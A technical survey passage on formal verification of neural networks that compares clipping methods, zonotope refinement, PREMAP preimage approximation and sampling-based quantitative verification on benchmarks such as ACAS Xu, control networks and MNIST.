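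Clipping removes more if the verifier splits the box first. If it splits the example square at x₁ = −0.5 and then clips the right half, x₂ can be at most −5/6 in that half, compared with at most −2/3 if it clips the whole square before splitting.

Relaxed clipping works best with few inputs because it narrows the range of xᵢ only if s is smaller than |aᵢ| times the width of that range. With two equally important inputs, it can still remove something if the linear bound falls short of proving the property by less than half of the bound's total variation over the box. With 3,072 equally important inputs, as in a small colour image, the shortfall must be less than about 0.03% of that variation.

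**Complete clipping** applies the inequality directly to the hidden neurons instead of first using it to shrink the input box. To find a neuron's lower bound, it minimizes the neuron's stored linear bound over the part of the box where a·x + c ≤ 0. As in INVPROP, a multiplier replaces the constraint, but here the objective and the constraint are both linear in the inputs. The best multiplier is therefore either zero or a value at which some input's coefficient changes sign, so the algorithm finds the exact minimum by sorting these values, without gradient ascent. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, the method was over 880 times faster than a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

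In the example, relaxed clipping gives an upper bound of 1.83 on the pre-activation x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, while complete clipping gives 1.5. Relaxed clipping is looser because it uses a box around the remaining triangular corner, and the box is twice as large as the triangle. The difference doesn't affect this proof because the neuron is always on, but the tighter bound would help if the neuron were unstable.

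*Clip-and-Verify* tests both methods on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the inputs. ACAS Xu uses the collision-avoidance networks from the second section, lsnc requires proofs that a controlled system is stable, and nn4sys covers networks used in databases and video streaming. The percentages are reductions in the number of subproblems, and the complete version includes relaxed clipping.

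| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time without / relaxed / complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | −64% | −79% | 281 / 150 / 169 s |
| lsnc | 142 million | −53% | −96% | 115 / 98 / 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | −48% | −52% | 1,581 / 1,166 / 2,846 s |

Clipping reduces the time much less than the number of subproblems. On lsnc, complete clipping cuts the number of subproblems by 96% but the time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem takes longer. On nn4sys, it removes few more subproblems than relaxed clipping does and takes more than twice as long. The times without clipping seem to come from the 2024 competition, so hardware differences may also affect the comparison. With clipping, the verifier proved one more property on ACAS Xu and no additional ones on the other two benchmarks.

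Clipping made more difference to what the verifier could prove in harder stability problems, where it must show that an energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, decreases throughout a large region of states. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN without clipping found no proof within three days. It found one in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the region was larger, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours. These regions are far larger than the neighbourhood of one image, so the verifier can gain more by discarding the states it has already proved safe.

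For image classifiers, *Clip-and-Verify* splits neurons instead of inputs. The linear constraints then come from the splits, such as the assumption that a certain neuron is off, rather than from the unsafe outputs. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 images, adding clipping to the same basic verifier raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126, but this gain is not evidence that the output constraint helps.

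### Carrying the unsafe set back through a zonotope

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) obtains a similar constraint from zonotopes. A zonotope is a hybrid zonotope without the binary variables and equations: the set of points c + Gβ, where the entries of β, called factors, range from −1 to 1. When a zonotope passes through a network, c and G change, but the factors that describe the input stay the same. Each unstable neuron adds one factor for its approximation error. Because the input and output sets share factors, an inequality on the outputs becomes an inequality on the inputs.

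In the two-neuron example, the input factors are simply β₁ = x₁ and β₂ = x₂. The output y₁ lies between (x₁ − x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which the method writes as (β₁ − β₂)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5β₃. This gives

y₂ − y₁ = 2 + 0.5β₁ + 1.5β₂ − 0.5β₃.

For an unsafe input, this expression must be at most 0 for some β₃ between −1 and 1. The most permissive choice is β₃ = 1, which leaves 0.5β₁ + 1.5β₂ ≤ −1.5, again the condition x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. The method adds this inequality to the input set and propagates the set again, with eight rounds of refinement after each split. Every step is a matrix operation, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once.

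The shared factors also help find counterexamples. The method picks the factors for an extreme point of the output zonotope in the direction of the unsafe set, reads off the corresponding input, and runs the network on it. On safenlp, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, this found 647 counterexamples in the first 50 iterations, while the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, found 257.

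Koller and colleagues measured the effect of the refinement by switching it off:

| | ACAS Xu, without | ACAS Xu, with | safenlp, without | safenlp, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average subproblems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
| Longest run | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
| Properties proved | 138 | 138 | 298 | 311 |
| Counterexamples found | 47 | 47 | 575 | 652 |

The refinement removed about 60% of the subproblems on ACAS Xu and 65% on safenlp. It shortened the longest run on ACAS Xu by only about half, because it makes each iteration slower. On safenlp, it led to 77 more counterexamples but only 13 more proofs. It probably helps find counterexamples because the points the method tries are more often unsafe as the input set shrinks around the unsafe inputs.

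With refinement, this tool solved 963 of the 1,080 safenlp cases on a laptop. α,β-CROWN had solved all of them on a server at VNN-COMP 2024, before it included clipping.

Both methods took part in VNN-COMP 2025, where α,β-CROWN came first of seven tools and CORA, the toolbox containing the zonotope method, came fourth (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). These rankings don't isolate the effect of the output constraint. The rules gave no bonus for speed, so a faster method scored more only if it solved extra cases within the time limit. CORA also entered only nine of the 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition again compared complete tools with settings chosen by their developers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

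## PREMAP: enclosing a preimage from inside and outside by splitting

When a classifier is wrong on part of an input region, a robustness proof fails for the whole region and gives no information about the part where the classifier is right. PREMAP describes that part as a set of polytopes. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) presented the method for under-approximations, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to over-approximations in 2025. The bounds come from CROWN, and most of what PREMAP adds concerns where to split the domain and which of the many valid bounds to use.

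### One polytope inside the preimage and one around it

Write the output constraint as g₁(x) ≥ 0, …, g_K(x) ≥ 0, where each gᵢ is a linear combination of the network's outputs plus a constant. For a classifier, gᵢ is the score of the chosen class minus the score of a rival. On a box B, bound propagation gives linear functions Lᵢ and Uᵢ such that

Lᵢ(x) ≤ gᵢ(x) ≤ Uᵢ(x)  for every x in B.

Let P be the set of x in B with every Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0, and Q the set of x in B with every Uᵢ(x) ≥ 0. Both are polytopes. P lies inside the preimage and Q contains the part of the preimage in B:

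- If x is in P, then gᵢ(x) ≥ Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i, so f(x) is in Y.
- If x is in B and f(x) is in Y, then Uᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i, so x is in Q.

A single polytope may fit the preimage badly. For example, if the target for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−3, 3] is now all outputs of at least 1, the preimage is [−3, −1] ∪ [1, 3]. The upper bound is still the constant 3, so Q is the whole domain. The lower bound is (α₁ − α₂)x, where α₁ and α₂ are the adjustable slopes of the lines below the two ReLUs. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 makes P = [1, 3], which is half the preimage and as long as any interval inside it. As before, cutting the domain at 0 gives the exact preimage.

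PREMAP therefore divides the domain into regions and returns one polytope for each. Zhang and colleagues call the result a disjoint union of polytopes. Because the polytopes don't overlap, the total volume is the sum of their volumes, which helps when proving what proportion of inputs is safe. Each run computes either the inner or the outer approximation, so enclosing a preimage from both sides takes two runs.

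### Choosing where to cut

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute one polytope for the whole domain.
2. For each region, estimate the gap in volume between its polytope and the part of the preimage in that region. Choose the region with the largest gap.
3. Split that region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by splitting on one unstable neuron.
4. Compute a polytope for each part, and replace the old polytope with these two.
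5. Return to step 2 until the union reaches a target volume or the algorithm reaches its iteration limit.

The user can stop at any time, because the union is a valid approximation after every round.

Computing a polytope's volume exactly is slow, so PREMAP estimates it by counting how many random points fall inside. The original experiments used 10,000 points. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in step 2 against choosing regions at random. Over five tasks, the rule reduced the average number of polytopes from 246 to 52 and the average time from 243 to 60 seconds.

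Forward verifiers often split the input box along its longest side. PREMAP instead tries splitting along each input, computes the polytopes for both halves, and keeps the split that gives the best total volume. In the same tests, this needed 52 polytopes on average, compared with 91 for the longest-side rule, but took 60 seconds instead of 46 because it tries every input in each round.

The 2025 version uses a better score for these trial cuts. Early in a run, the inner polytopes are often empty whichever input the algorithm cuts, so every option has volume zero and the algorithm can't use volume to choose between them. The new score also counts how close each sample comes to satisfying the constraints. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduced the running time by 51.0% for inner approximations and 49.6% for outer ones.

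For neuron splitting, PREMAP picks the neuron that divides the samples most evenly between on and off.

### Tuning the slopes for volume

A forward verifier adjusts the slopes α to maximize the lower bound's minimum over the region, but this can be the wrong goal for a preimage. In the |x| example, the minimum of (α₁ − α₂)x on [−3, 3] is highest when the slopes are equal. The lower bound is then 0 everywhere, so it never reaches 1 and P is empty. With the slopes that give P = [1, 3], the minimum is −3.

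PREMAP adjusts the slopes to increase the volume of P instead. With N samples x₁, …, x_N in region B, the estimated volume is vol(B)/N times the number of samples at which the smallest Lᵢ is at least 0. This count jumps in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace the jump with a sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the minimum with a smooth approximation, −log Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ). The two combine into a simple formula:

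volume ≈ vol(B)/N · Σⱼ 1/(1 + Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ(xⱼ))).

A sample that satisfies three constraints by a margin of 3 each contributes 0.87. If it violates one of them by 3 instead, it contributes 0.05. Gradient ascent on this formula adjusts the slopes, keeping each between 0 and 1. For an outer approximation, PREMAP replaces Lᵢ with Uᵢ and minimizes the formula.

The samples don't weaken the guarantee. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the samples only influence which valid bound PREMAP uses. An unlucky sample can produce a small inner polytope but never a false one. The reported coverage, on the other hand, is an estimate. (Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the preimage. For an outer approximation, this is the approximation ratio.)

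### Enforcing a neuron split

Splitting on a neuron with pre-activation z makes its ReLU exactly linear on each side, so that neuron no longer needs a triangle relaxation. Each side also contains fewer inputs, so the bounds on all the other neurons could be tighter. Solving linear programs would give those bounds but would be slow, so the 2025 version of PREMAP uses Lagrange multipliers, as α,β-CROWN does.

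When the backward substitution reaches the split neuron's layer, PREMAP adds βz to the lower bound on the side where z ≤ 0 and subtracts βz on the other side, with β ≥ 0. Neither change raises the bound on its side, so the bound remains valid. The term can still improve the final bound because it changes the coefficients that the substitution carries into earlier layers, which can reduce the effect of the triangles there. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, there are no earlier triangles, so the term can only lower the bound. PREMAP optimizes β together with the slopes, using the same volume formula.

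Neuron splits are also difficult in deeper layers, where the set z = 0 is usually bent and a polytope cannot follow it. For an inner approximation, a safe method assigns a point to the z ≥ 0 piece only if a linear lower bound on z is at least 0 there, and to the z < 0 piece only if a linear upper bound is below 0. The method leaves out points that meet neither condition. Zhang and colleagues write that any linear function between the two bounds can serve as the dividing plane. This keeps the pieces disjoint, but a point on the wrong side of the true boundary would then be certified using bounds that don't apply to it, so the guarantee needs the stricter conditions.

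Because of this strip, a split can reduce the covered volume. Zhang and colleagues prove that the inner volume never shrinks if the slopes follow a fixed rule and all neurons in earlier layers are stable. Optimizing the slopes also breaks this guarantee, since a gradient step on a sampled formula can shrink the true volume. Zhang and colleagues optimize them anyway because it helps considerably in practice.

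### The parking example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two hidden layers of ten neurons and assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots. The lots are the quadrants of the square [0, 2]². The target is the set of outputs in which lot 1 has the highest score. Its preimage should be lot 1 itself, [0, 1]².

Zhang and colleagues print the boundary lines of the polytopes at each step but not the coverage. The percentages below are the areas between those lines as shares of the unit square. For the inner approximation, Zhang and colleagues started from [0, 1]² rather than the full domain.

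| Inner approximation | Share of lot 1 |
| --- | --- |
| One polytope | 60% |
| One polytope, slopes optimized for volume | 65% |
| Two polytopes, after a neuron split | 71% |
| Two polytopes, after an input split at x₂ = 0.5 | 84% |

The two splits are alternatives, each applied to the original region. The first polytope leaves out area at the top, next to one rival lot, and on the right, next to another. After the input split, the lower half is far from the lot above, so the bound against that lot no longer excludes anything there. The inner polytope now covers 91% of the lower half and 76% of the upper half. The upper half has the larger gap, so PREMAP would split it next.

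The multipliers make a small difference here. In one subregion, they move a boundary line from x₂ = 2.09x₁ − 1.72 to x₂ = 1.88x₁ − 1.57, which recovers about a fifth of the area still missing. For the outer approximation, which starts from the full [0, 2]², optimizing the slopes reduces the ratio from 1.54 to 1.39 before any split.

The published timings are for a different parking network, one with all 20 neurons in a single layer, that the exact method could also handle. The targets were coverage of at least 0.90 for the inner approximation and at most 1.10 for the outer one. For lot 1, PREMAP reached 0.957 and 1.092 with four polytopes each, and each run took 1.1 seconds. The exact preimage has ten polytopes and took 52 minutes to compute.

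INVPROP did slightly better on outer approximations for this network, with an average ratio over the four lots of 1.059 in 0.84 seconds, compared with 1.081 in 1.15 seconds for PREMAP. PREMAP was faster and more accurate on inner approximations. INVPROP has to obtain these indirectly, by over-approximating the set of inputs that violate each constraint and removing that over-approximation from the domain.

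### Controllers with four to eight inputs

The larger control tests use three networks from the 2022 verification competition. The cart-pole network has four inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The Lunarlander network, which lands a spacecraft on a pad, has eight inputs and the same hidden layer sizes. The Dubinsrejoin network, which steers an aircraft into formation behind another, has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. In each case, the preimage is the set of states in which the controller takes a given action.

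With targets of 0.75 and 1.25, Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with the version of INVPROP in auto_LiRPA:

| Controller | Method | Inner coverage | Time | Outer ratio | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | INVPROP | 0.760 | 20 s | 1.119 | 225 s |
| | PREMAP | 0.766 | 13 s | 1.242 | 6 s |
| Lunarlander | INVPROP | 0.756 | 325 s | 1.378 | 358 s |
| | PREMAP | 0.759 | 8 s | 1.247 | 50 s |
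| Dubinsrejoin | INVPROP | 0.441 | 361 s | 1.876 | 361 s |
| | PREMAP | 0.765 | 13 s | 1.232 | 9 s |

PREMAP was faster in every test and reached every target, while INVPROP missed three. Zhang and colleagues also claim that PREMAP was more precise throughout, but INVPROP's outer set is tighter for cart-pole, where PREMAP stopped once it had met its target. The comparison mainly shows the value of choosing splits well, since INVPROP's tighter hidden bounds did not make up for its weaker splitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, but INVPROP's computation grows quadratically with depth, while the computation PREMAP needs to use the output constraint grows only linearly.

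PREMAP needs more polytopes and more time as the domain grows. For Dubinsrejoin, tripling the range of one input raised the number of polytopes in the inner approximation from 211 to 677 and the time from 183 to 590 seconds. The outer approximation needed only 20 polytopes for the original domain and 43 for the larger one.

Outer approximations seem to need little computation in these tests partly because the preimages fill much of their domains. If a preimage takes up 80% of a box, the box itself has a ratio of 1.25 and meets the target without any analysis of the network. An unsafe set that fills 1% of the domain would start from a ratio of 100. The results are therefore little evidence of how well PREMAP would enclose a small unsafe set, which is the usual task in backward reachability.

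### Images of digits

For images, PREMAP splits neurons. Zhang and colleagues tested this on an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 neurons. The domain contains every image that differs from a given image by at most ε in each pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The preimage is the part of this domain that the network classifies correctly. The target coverage was 0.75.

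| ε | Polytopes without / with multipliers | Coverage without / with | Time without / with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | 2 / 2 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 3 / 3 s |
| 0.07 | 247 / 40 | 0.752 / 0.756 | 131 / 29 s |
| 0.08 | 522 / 290 | 0.751 / 0.751 | 306 / 218 s |
| 0.09 | 733 / 563 | 0.165 / 0.751 | 507 / 366 s |

The reported precision gain of up to 58.6% comes from the last row, where coverage rose from 16.5% to 75.1%. The gain is in percentage points, and coverage became about 4.5 times as large.

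The multipliers helped less when the attacker could set a small patch of pixels to any value. For a 4-by-4 patch in the centre, coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.43. For an 8-by-7 patch in the corner, it rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The multipliers did not improve outer approximations, where the optimized values of β stayed close to zero. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the volume formula is nearly flat there, which would make the gradient too small to be of much use.

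At ε = 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned no result for one image within its five-minute limit. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that appear to cover the whole domain. This doesn't prove robustness, because the polytopes could still miss a small part of the domain, and any misclassified images would be there. If all of 10,000 random samples lie in the polytopes, the missed part is probably less than 0.03% of the domain.

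This gap between coverage and robustness is large in high dimensions. Suppose a linear bound depends equally on all 784 pixels, and each pixel varies independently and uniformly. The bound's minimum, at one corner of the domain, is then about 48 standard deviations below its average. The bound can therefore be positive on almost the entire volume even when it is negative at that corner and the robustness proof fails. The same effect makes coverage fall abruptly once the bounds become a little too loose. When the average value of such a bound drops from three standard deviations above zero to three below, the share of the domain where it is positive falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

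### The 2025 successor

Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, redesigned the neuron-splitting version for larger networks. They made three main changes:

- **Tighter bounds after a split.** The earlier version recalculated only the bounds on the final output. The new one also updates the hidden layers after the split neuron and works back to earlier layers and the input. For the earlier layers and the input, it uses the same formula as relaxed clipping.
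- **New samples when the old ones run out.** Each split divides the samples between two regions, so after ten even splits only about one in a thousand remains. The new version tops them up. When random points in the box rarely hit the region, it starts from a point inside and repeatedly jumps to a random position along a random line.
- **A different choice of neuron.** An even division of the samples gives no indication of how much a split will tighten the bounds. The new score estimates how much error the neuron's relaxation adds when the neuron is off, and multiplies it by the neuron's coefficient in the output bound. A neuron with a large triangle but little influence on the output therefore gets a low score.

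Björklund and colleagues tested twelve scoring formulas and found the old balance rule among the worst. In their ablation, the new way of choosing neurons helped more than the tighter bounds, and using both worked best.

The new version can also skip a branch that contains no samples. An inner approximation loses at most a little volume this way, but an outer approximation would have to keep the branch because part of the preimage could be there.

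With neuron splitting on both sides and a ten-minute limit, the two versions compare as follows on inner approximations:

| Task | Coverage, old / new | Time, old / new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 0.916 / 0.918 | 0.39 / 0.05 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 0.905 / 0.931 | 5.57 / 0.16 s |
| Lunarlander | 0.574 / 0.750 | 600 / 37 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.424 / 0.750 | 600 / 118 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 0.000 / 0.207 | 600 / 596 s |

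Björklund and colleagues describe the speed-up on these tasks as at least tenfold. The table supports this for collision avoidance and Lunarlander. The new version is about eight times faster on parking and at least five times faster on cart-pole, where the old version ran out of time before reaching the target. Neither version came close to the target of 0.75 on Dubinsrejoin.

The largest tests use 32 by 32 pixel colour images of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects, so the networks have 3,072 inputs. An attacker can change a patch of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels at a fixed position. One type of network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons, and the other is convolutional with 33,664 ReLU neurons, 28,800 of them in the first layer.

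The traffic-sign tests used 500 combinations of image and patch for each network. The new version reached 90% coverage in 408 cases for the fully connected network, up from 351, and in 358 for the convolutional network, up from 244. Excluding the many cases that need no splitting, the total for the two networks rises from 115 to 359 out of 634. Björklund and colleagues report that the original PREMAP handled almost half of the convolutional network's cases, even though they call such networks infeasible for it.

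These problems are much smaller than the network's size suggests, because only a patch of the image varies. Each first-layer neuron sees only 3 by 3 pixels, so a 6-by-6 patch can affect at most 2,048 of the layer's 28,800 neurons, or 7%. The other first-layer neurons have fixed values and need no relaxation. Perturbing the entire image could make far more neurons unstable, but Björklund and colleagues did not test this.

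### Input splitting or neuron splitting

PREMAP uses one type of split throughout a run. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on small regions of the controllers' domains, where both reached the target coverage of 0.75:

| Controller | Inputs | Polytopes, input / neuron splitting | Time, input / neuron splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3 / 106 | 4 / 13 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 36 / 134 | 35 / 14 s |
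| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 2 / 226 | 4 / 35 s |

Input splitting needs far fewer pieces because one cut narrows the bounds on every neuron that depends on that input. This can make several of them stable, while a neuron split is certain to stabilize only one. But trying a split on every input takes time, which is why neuron splitting was faster on Lunarlander despite producing almost four times as many polytopes.

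The advantage of input splitting shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If a neuron depends equally on four inputs, halving the range of one of them narrows its pre-activation bounds by 12.5%. With 784 inputs, the bounds narrow by only 0.06%. Trying a split on each input would also mean bounding 1,568 boxes per round, which Zhang and colleagues note can exceed a GPU's memory.

Splitting a neuron removes its whole triangle, regardless of the number of inputs. Neuron splitting can also end with an exact approximation, because the network is linear in each region once every neuron is stable there. Input splitting has no such end point, because some boxes still cross a bent boundary after any finite number of cuts, unless the cuts happen to follow the bend.

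Splitting may not reach that end point in practice, because n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The number of unstable neurons depends on both how many inputs can vary and how far they can move. Two polytopes covered the MNIST domain when all 784 pixels could change by up to 0.06, but 678 polytopes covered less than half of the preimage when only 16 pixels could vary and each could take any value.

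More inputs still make neuron splitting harder, because each free input widens the pre-activation bounds and leaves more neurons unstable. They also make the domain's volume grow faster with ε. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplied the volume by about 10⁵² and increased the number of polytopes needed from 2 to 40, even with multipliers.

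## What share of inputs is safe: quantitative verification

PREMAP's inner polytopes contain only inputs that the network handles correctly, so their total volume gives a lower limit on the share of safe inputs. A quantitative property sets a target for that share. Zhang and colleagues write it as (I, O, p), where I is a set of inputs, O is a set of acceptable outputs and p is a number between 0 and 1. A network f satisfies the property if

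vol({x in I : f(x) in O}) ≥ p · vol(I).

Setting p = 1 gives ordinary forward verification when O includes its boundary, because a continuous network that gives a bad output at one point then also gives bad outputs in a small region of nonzero volume around it.

### Closing in on the true share

The property holds if an under-approximation of the preimage covers at least a share p of I, and it fails if an over-approximation covers less than p.

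The two-neuron network from the first section, f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), illustrates how the two limits approach the true safe share. Its inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and outputs of at least −0.5 now count as safe, so the true share is 64.06%.

Over the whole box, the triangle relaxations give

−x₁ − 1 ≤ f(x) ≤ −(5/3)x₁ − x₂/3 + 2/3.

The lower bound is at least −0.5 when x₁ ≤ −0.5, which holds on 25% of the box. The upper bound is at least −0.5 when 10x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 7, which holds on 80% of the box. The true share must therefore lie between 25% and 80%.

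Splitting the first neuron cuts the box at x₁ = 0. The left half is safe, as the first section showed. In the right half, the inner polytope is x₁ ≤ 0.25 and the outer one is 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. Splitting the second neuron as well makes the network linear in every part, so the lower and upper bounds on the safe share are equal.

| Neurons split | Safe share | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
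| None | 25% to 80% | open | open | open |
| First | 62.5% to 75% | proved | open | refuted |
| Both | 64.06% | proved | refuted | refuted |

### PREMAP's algorithm and its two theorems

PREMAP's verification algorithm uses only the lower limit. In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues give these steps:

1. Compute an inner approximation of the preimage within I. If I is not a box, start from a box around it and add the inequalities that define I to every polytope.
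2. Estimate the volume of the approximation from random samples.
3. If the estimate reaches p · vol(I), compute the volume exactly. If the exact volume also reaches it, answer "true".
4. If no region has an unstable neuron left, answer "false".
5. Otherwise, split a region and return to step 2. At the iteration limit, answer "unknown".

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true". It is complete if it always returns a result and the property fails whenever that result is "false".

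By the first theorem, the algorithm is sound with input splitting. The polytopes lie inside the preimage, so if they fill at least a share p of I, so does the preimage. By the second, the algorithm is sound and complete with neuron splitting, provided the network is piecewise linear. Once every neuron is stable, the polytopes form the exact preimage (see the previous section), so if their volume is still too small, the property is false.

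Completeness assumes that there is no iteration limit. In practice, the algorithm may stop at "unknown" long before every neuron is stable.

With input splitting, the algorithm can rarely answer "false", because a small inner approximation may mean either that the property fails or only that the bounds are loose. Computing an outer approximation as well would help in both cases. In the example, the upper limit from the outer approximation refutes p = 0.8 after one split, while PREMAP's algorithm has to split both neurons.

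### Four proofs

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on the parking network and on three control tasks:

| Task | Inputs | Target p | Share proved | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 2 | 0.95 | 95.2% | 0.9 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 4, one fixed | 0.90 | 90.8% | 5.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.90 | 90.0% | 12.1 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 0.90 | 90.0% | 429 s |

In the collision-avoidance scenario, the aircraft is level or climbing while a second aircraft descends below it, so the correct advisory is "clear of conflict". Six polytopes were enough to prove that the network gives this advisory for at least 90.8% of the scenario. The network may also be right on the remaining 9.2%, because the algorithm stops once it reaches its target coverage. In the Lunarlander scenario, the spacecraft is falling fast and should fire its main engine.

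### Exact volumes and sampled ones

Step 3 is practical only for networks with few inputs, because Zhang and colleagues compute exact volumes with Qhull, which works with the corners of a polytope. Even a box has 2ᵈ corners in d dimensions, or 256 for Lunarlander and about 10²³⁶ for an image of 784 pixels. The coverage figures for images in the previous section are therefore sampled estimates.

Sampling guides the splits and slopes and can indicate when an exact volume is worth computing, but it cannot replace the exact comparison. With 10,000 random points, a set that fills 89.7% of I will appear to fill at least 90% about one time in six. Checking the estimate after every split makes such a false pass more likely.

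The original paper includes the exact check for this reason. The algorithm in the 2025 paper returns "true" based on the estimate alone, although the paper's soundness proof still assumes exact volumes. The original paper describes the 90.8% for collision avoidance as exact. The 2025 paper does not make clear whether the two shares of 90.0% are exact or sampled. If they are sampled, a small sampling error could mean that either true share is below the target.

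Björklund and colleagues also describe their quantitative guarantees as exact, but their algorithm stops based on estimated coverage. The guarantee therefore applies to the inputs inside the polytopes, not to the share of inputs that the polytopes cover.

If an estimate is good enough, it is easier to run the network on random inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 samples give a lower bound on the safe share that is 1.9 percentage points below the measured share, with 99.9% confidence. A million samples reduce the margin to 0.2 points. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the network or the dimension of its input. Random testing doesn't produce a map of the safe region, which is the other reason to compute polytopes.

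### Proving a share with an over-approximation

Both PREMAP papers say that over-approximations cannot be used for sound quantitative verification, because they include points outside the preimage. This is true of an over-approximation of the safe inputs, which can only refute a property. An over-approximation of the unsafe inputs can prove one. If Q contains every input in I whose output lies outside O, everything in I outside Q is safe, and

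safe share ≥ 1 − vol(Q)/vol(I).

In the example with one neuron split, the relaxation places all unsafe inputs in x₁ > 0.25, which is 37.5% of the box. At least 62.5% of the box is therefore safe, the same lower limit as before. The two limits agree because PREMAP's inner polytope on a region is the set where every lower bound Lᵢ is at least 0. The rest of the region, where some Lᵢ is negative, contains all of the region's unsafe inputs, so PREMAP's proofs amount to over-approximating the complement of the safe set.

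The complement of O is harder to handle when O has several constraints. If K linear inequalities define O, an output is unacceptable when it violates any one of them, so the complement is a union of K half-spaces. A method that accepts only one set of linear inequalities at a time needs K runs, which give K over-approximations Q₁, …, Q_K.

Adding up the sets' volumes gives a valid upper bound on the unsafe share, but it counts overlaps more than once. If three sets each fill 4% of I, the sum proves that at least 88% of I is safe. If the three sets overlap completely, they fill only 4% together, and the proved share would be 96%. Correcting for all overlaps among K sets by inclusion-exclusion takes up to 2ᴷ − 1 volumes, or 255 for the eight rival advisories in vertical collision avoidance.

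This is how Zhang and colleagues obtained the INVPROP under-approximations described in the previous section. On the parking network, which has three constraints, these took an average of 2.40 seconds, almost three times as long as the over-approximations. PREMAP avoids the overlaps by intersecting the bounds for all the constraints within each region. Alternatively, the network itself can compute the smallest of the K margins, so that a single output has to be non-negative. This needs only one run but adds ReLUs, which can loosen the bounds.

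### Counting violations by tossing coins

#DNN-Verification, the counting problem described in the first section, asks for the share of inputs that violate a property. Exact counting soon becomes too slow, so Marzari and colleagues also developed a randomized method called CountingProVe:

1. Try to count the violations exactly within a fraction of a second.
2. If time runs out, sample some violations and cut the box at their median along one input. Toss a coin to choose which side to keep.
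3. Repeat until the exact count succeeds, after s cuts.
4. Multiply the number of violations found by 2ˢ to account for the discarded sides, then by 2^(−β) as a safety margin. Divide by the size of the original box to get a rate.

Each violation survives each coin toss with probability ½, so before the safety margin is applied, the estimate equals the true rate on average, wherever the cuts fall. By Markov's inequality, the reduced estimate exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe takes the lowest of t independent estimates, which is too high only if all of them are, so the probability of error is at most 2^(−βt). The experiments used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which lowers the bound on the probability of error from about 99% for a single run to 0.8%.

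Applying the method to the safe inputs gives an upper limit on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues assign the whole interval the same 99.2% confidence as each limit, but either limit could be wrong, so their argument supports only 98.4% for the interval.

On a network with two inputs, the exact count took 234 minutes and gave a violation rate of 20.78%. CountingProVe took 42 minutes and gave an interval from 19.7% to 22.6%. On one ACAS Xu network, the exact count had not finished after 24 hours, and CountingProVe took 246 minutes and gave an interval from 0.45% to 5.01%.

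Random testing does much better than CountingProVe on the same ACAS Xu problem. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ran the network on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds and found violations in 0.75% of them. At 99.9% confidence, the sampling error is about 0.03 percentage points. CountingProVe's interval is also only a statistical guarantee, so it has no advantage here, though it might have one when violations are too rare for random inputs to find.

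### Testing boxes with random samples

The same paper introduces ε-ProVe, which also finds where the safe inputs are. It draws n random inputs from a box and marks the box as safe if the network handles all of them correctly, or unsafe if it fails on all of them. Otherwise it halves the box and tests both parts, down to a minimum side length ε.

The guarantee is based on a result Wilks published in 1942. If less than a fraction R of a box is safe, the probability that all n samples pass is below Rⁿ. For R = 0.995, 1,379 samples bring this probability below 0.1%. Testing many boxes makes it more likely that at least one box below the threshold passes, so ε-ProVe uses 3,500 samples per box. Marzari and colleagues calculate that, for up to 10,000 boxes, 3,250 samples per box are enough to give 99.9% confidence that every box returned is at least 99.5% safe.

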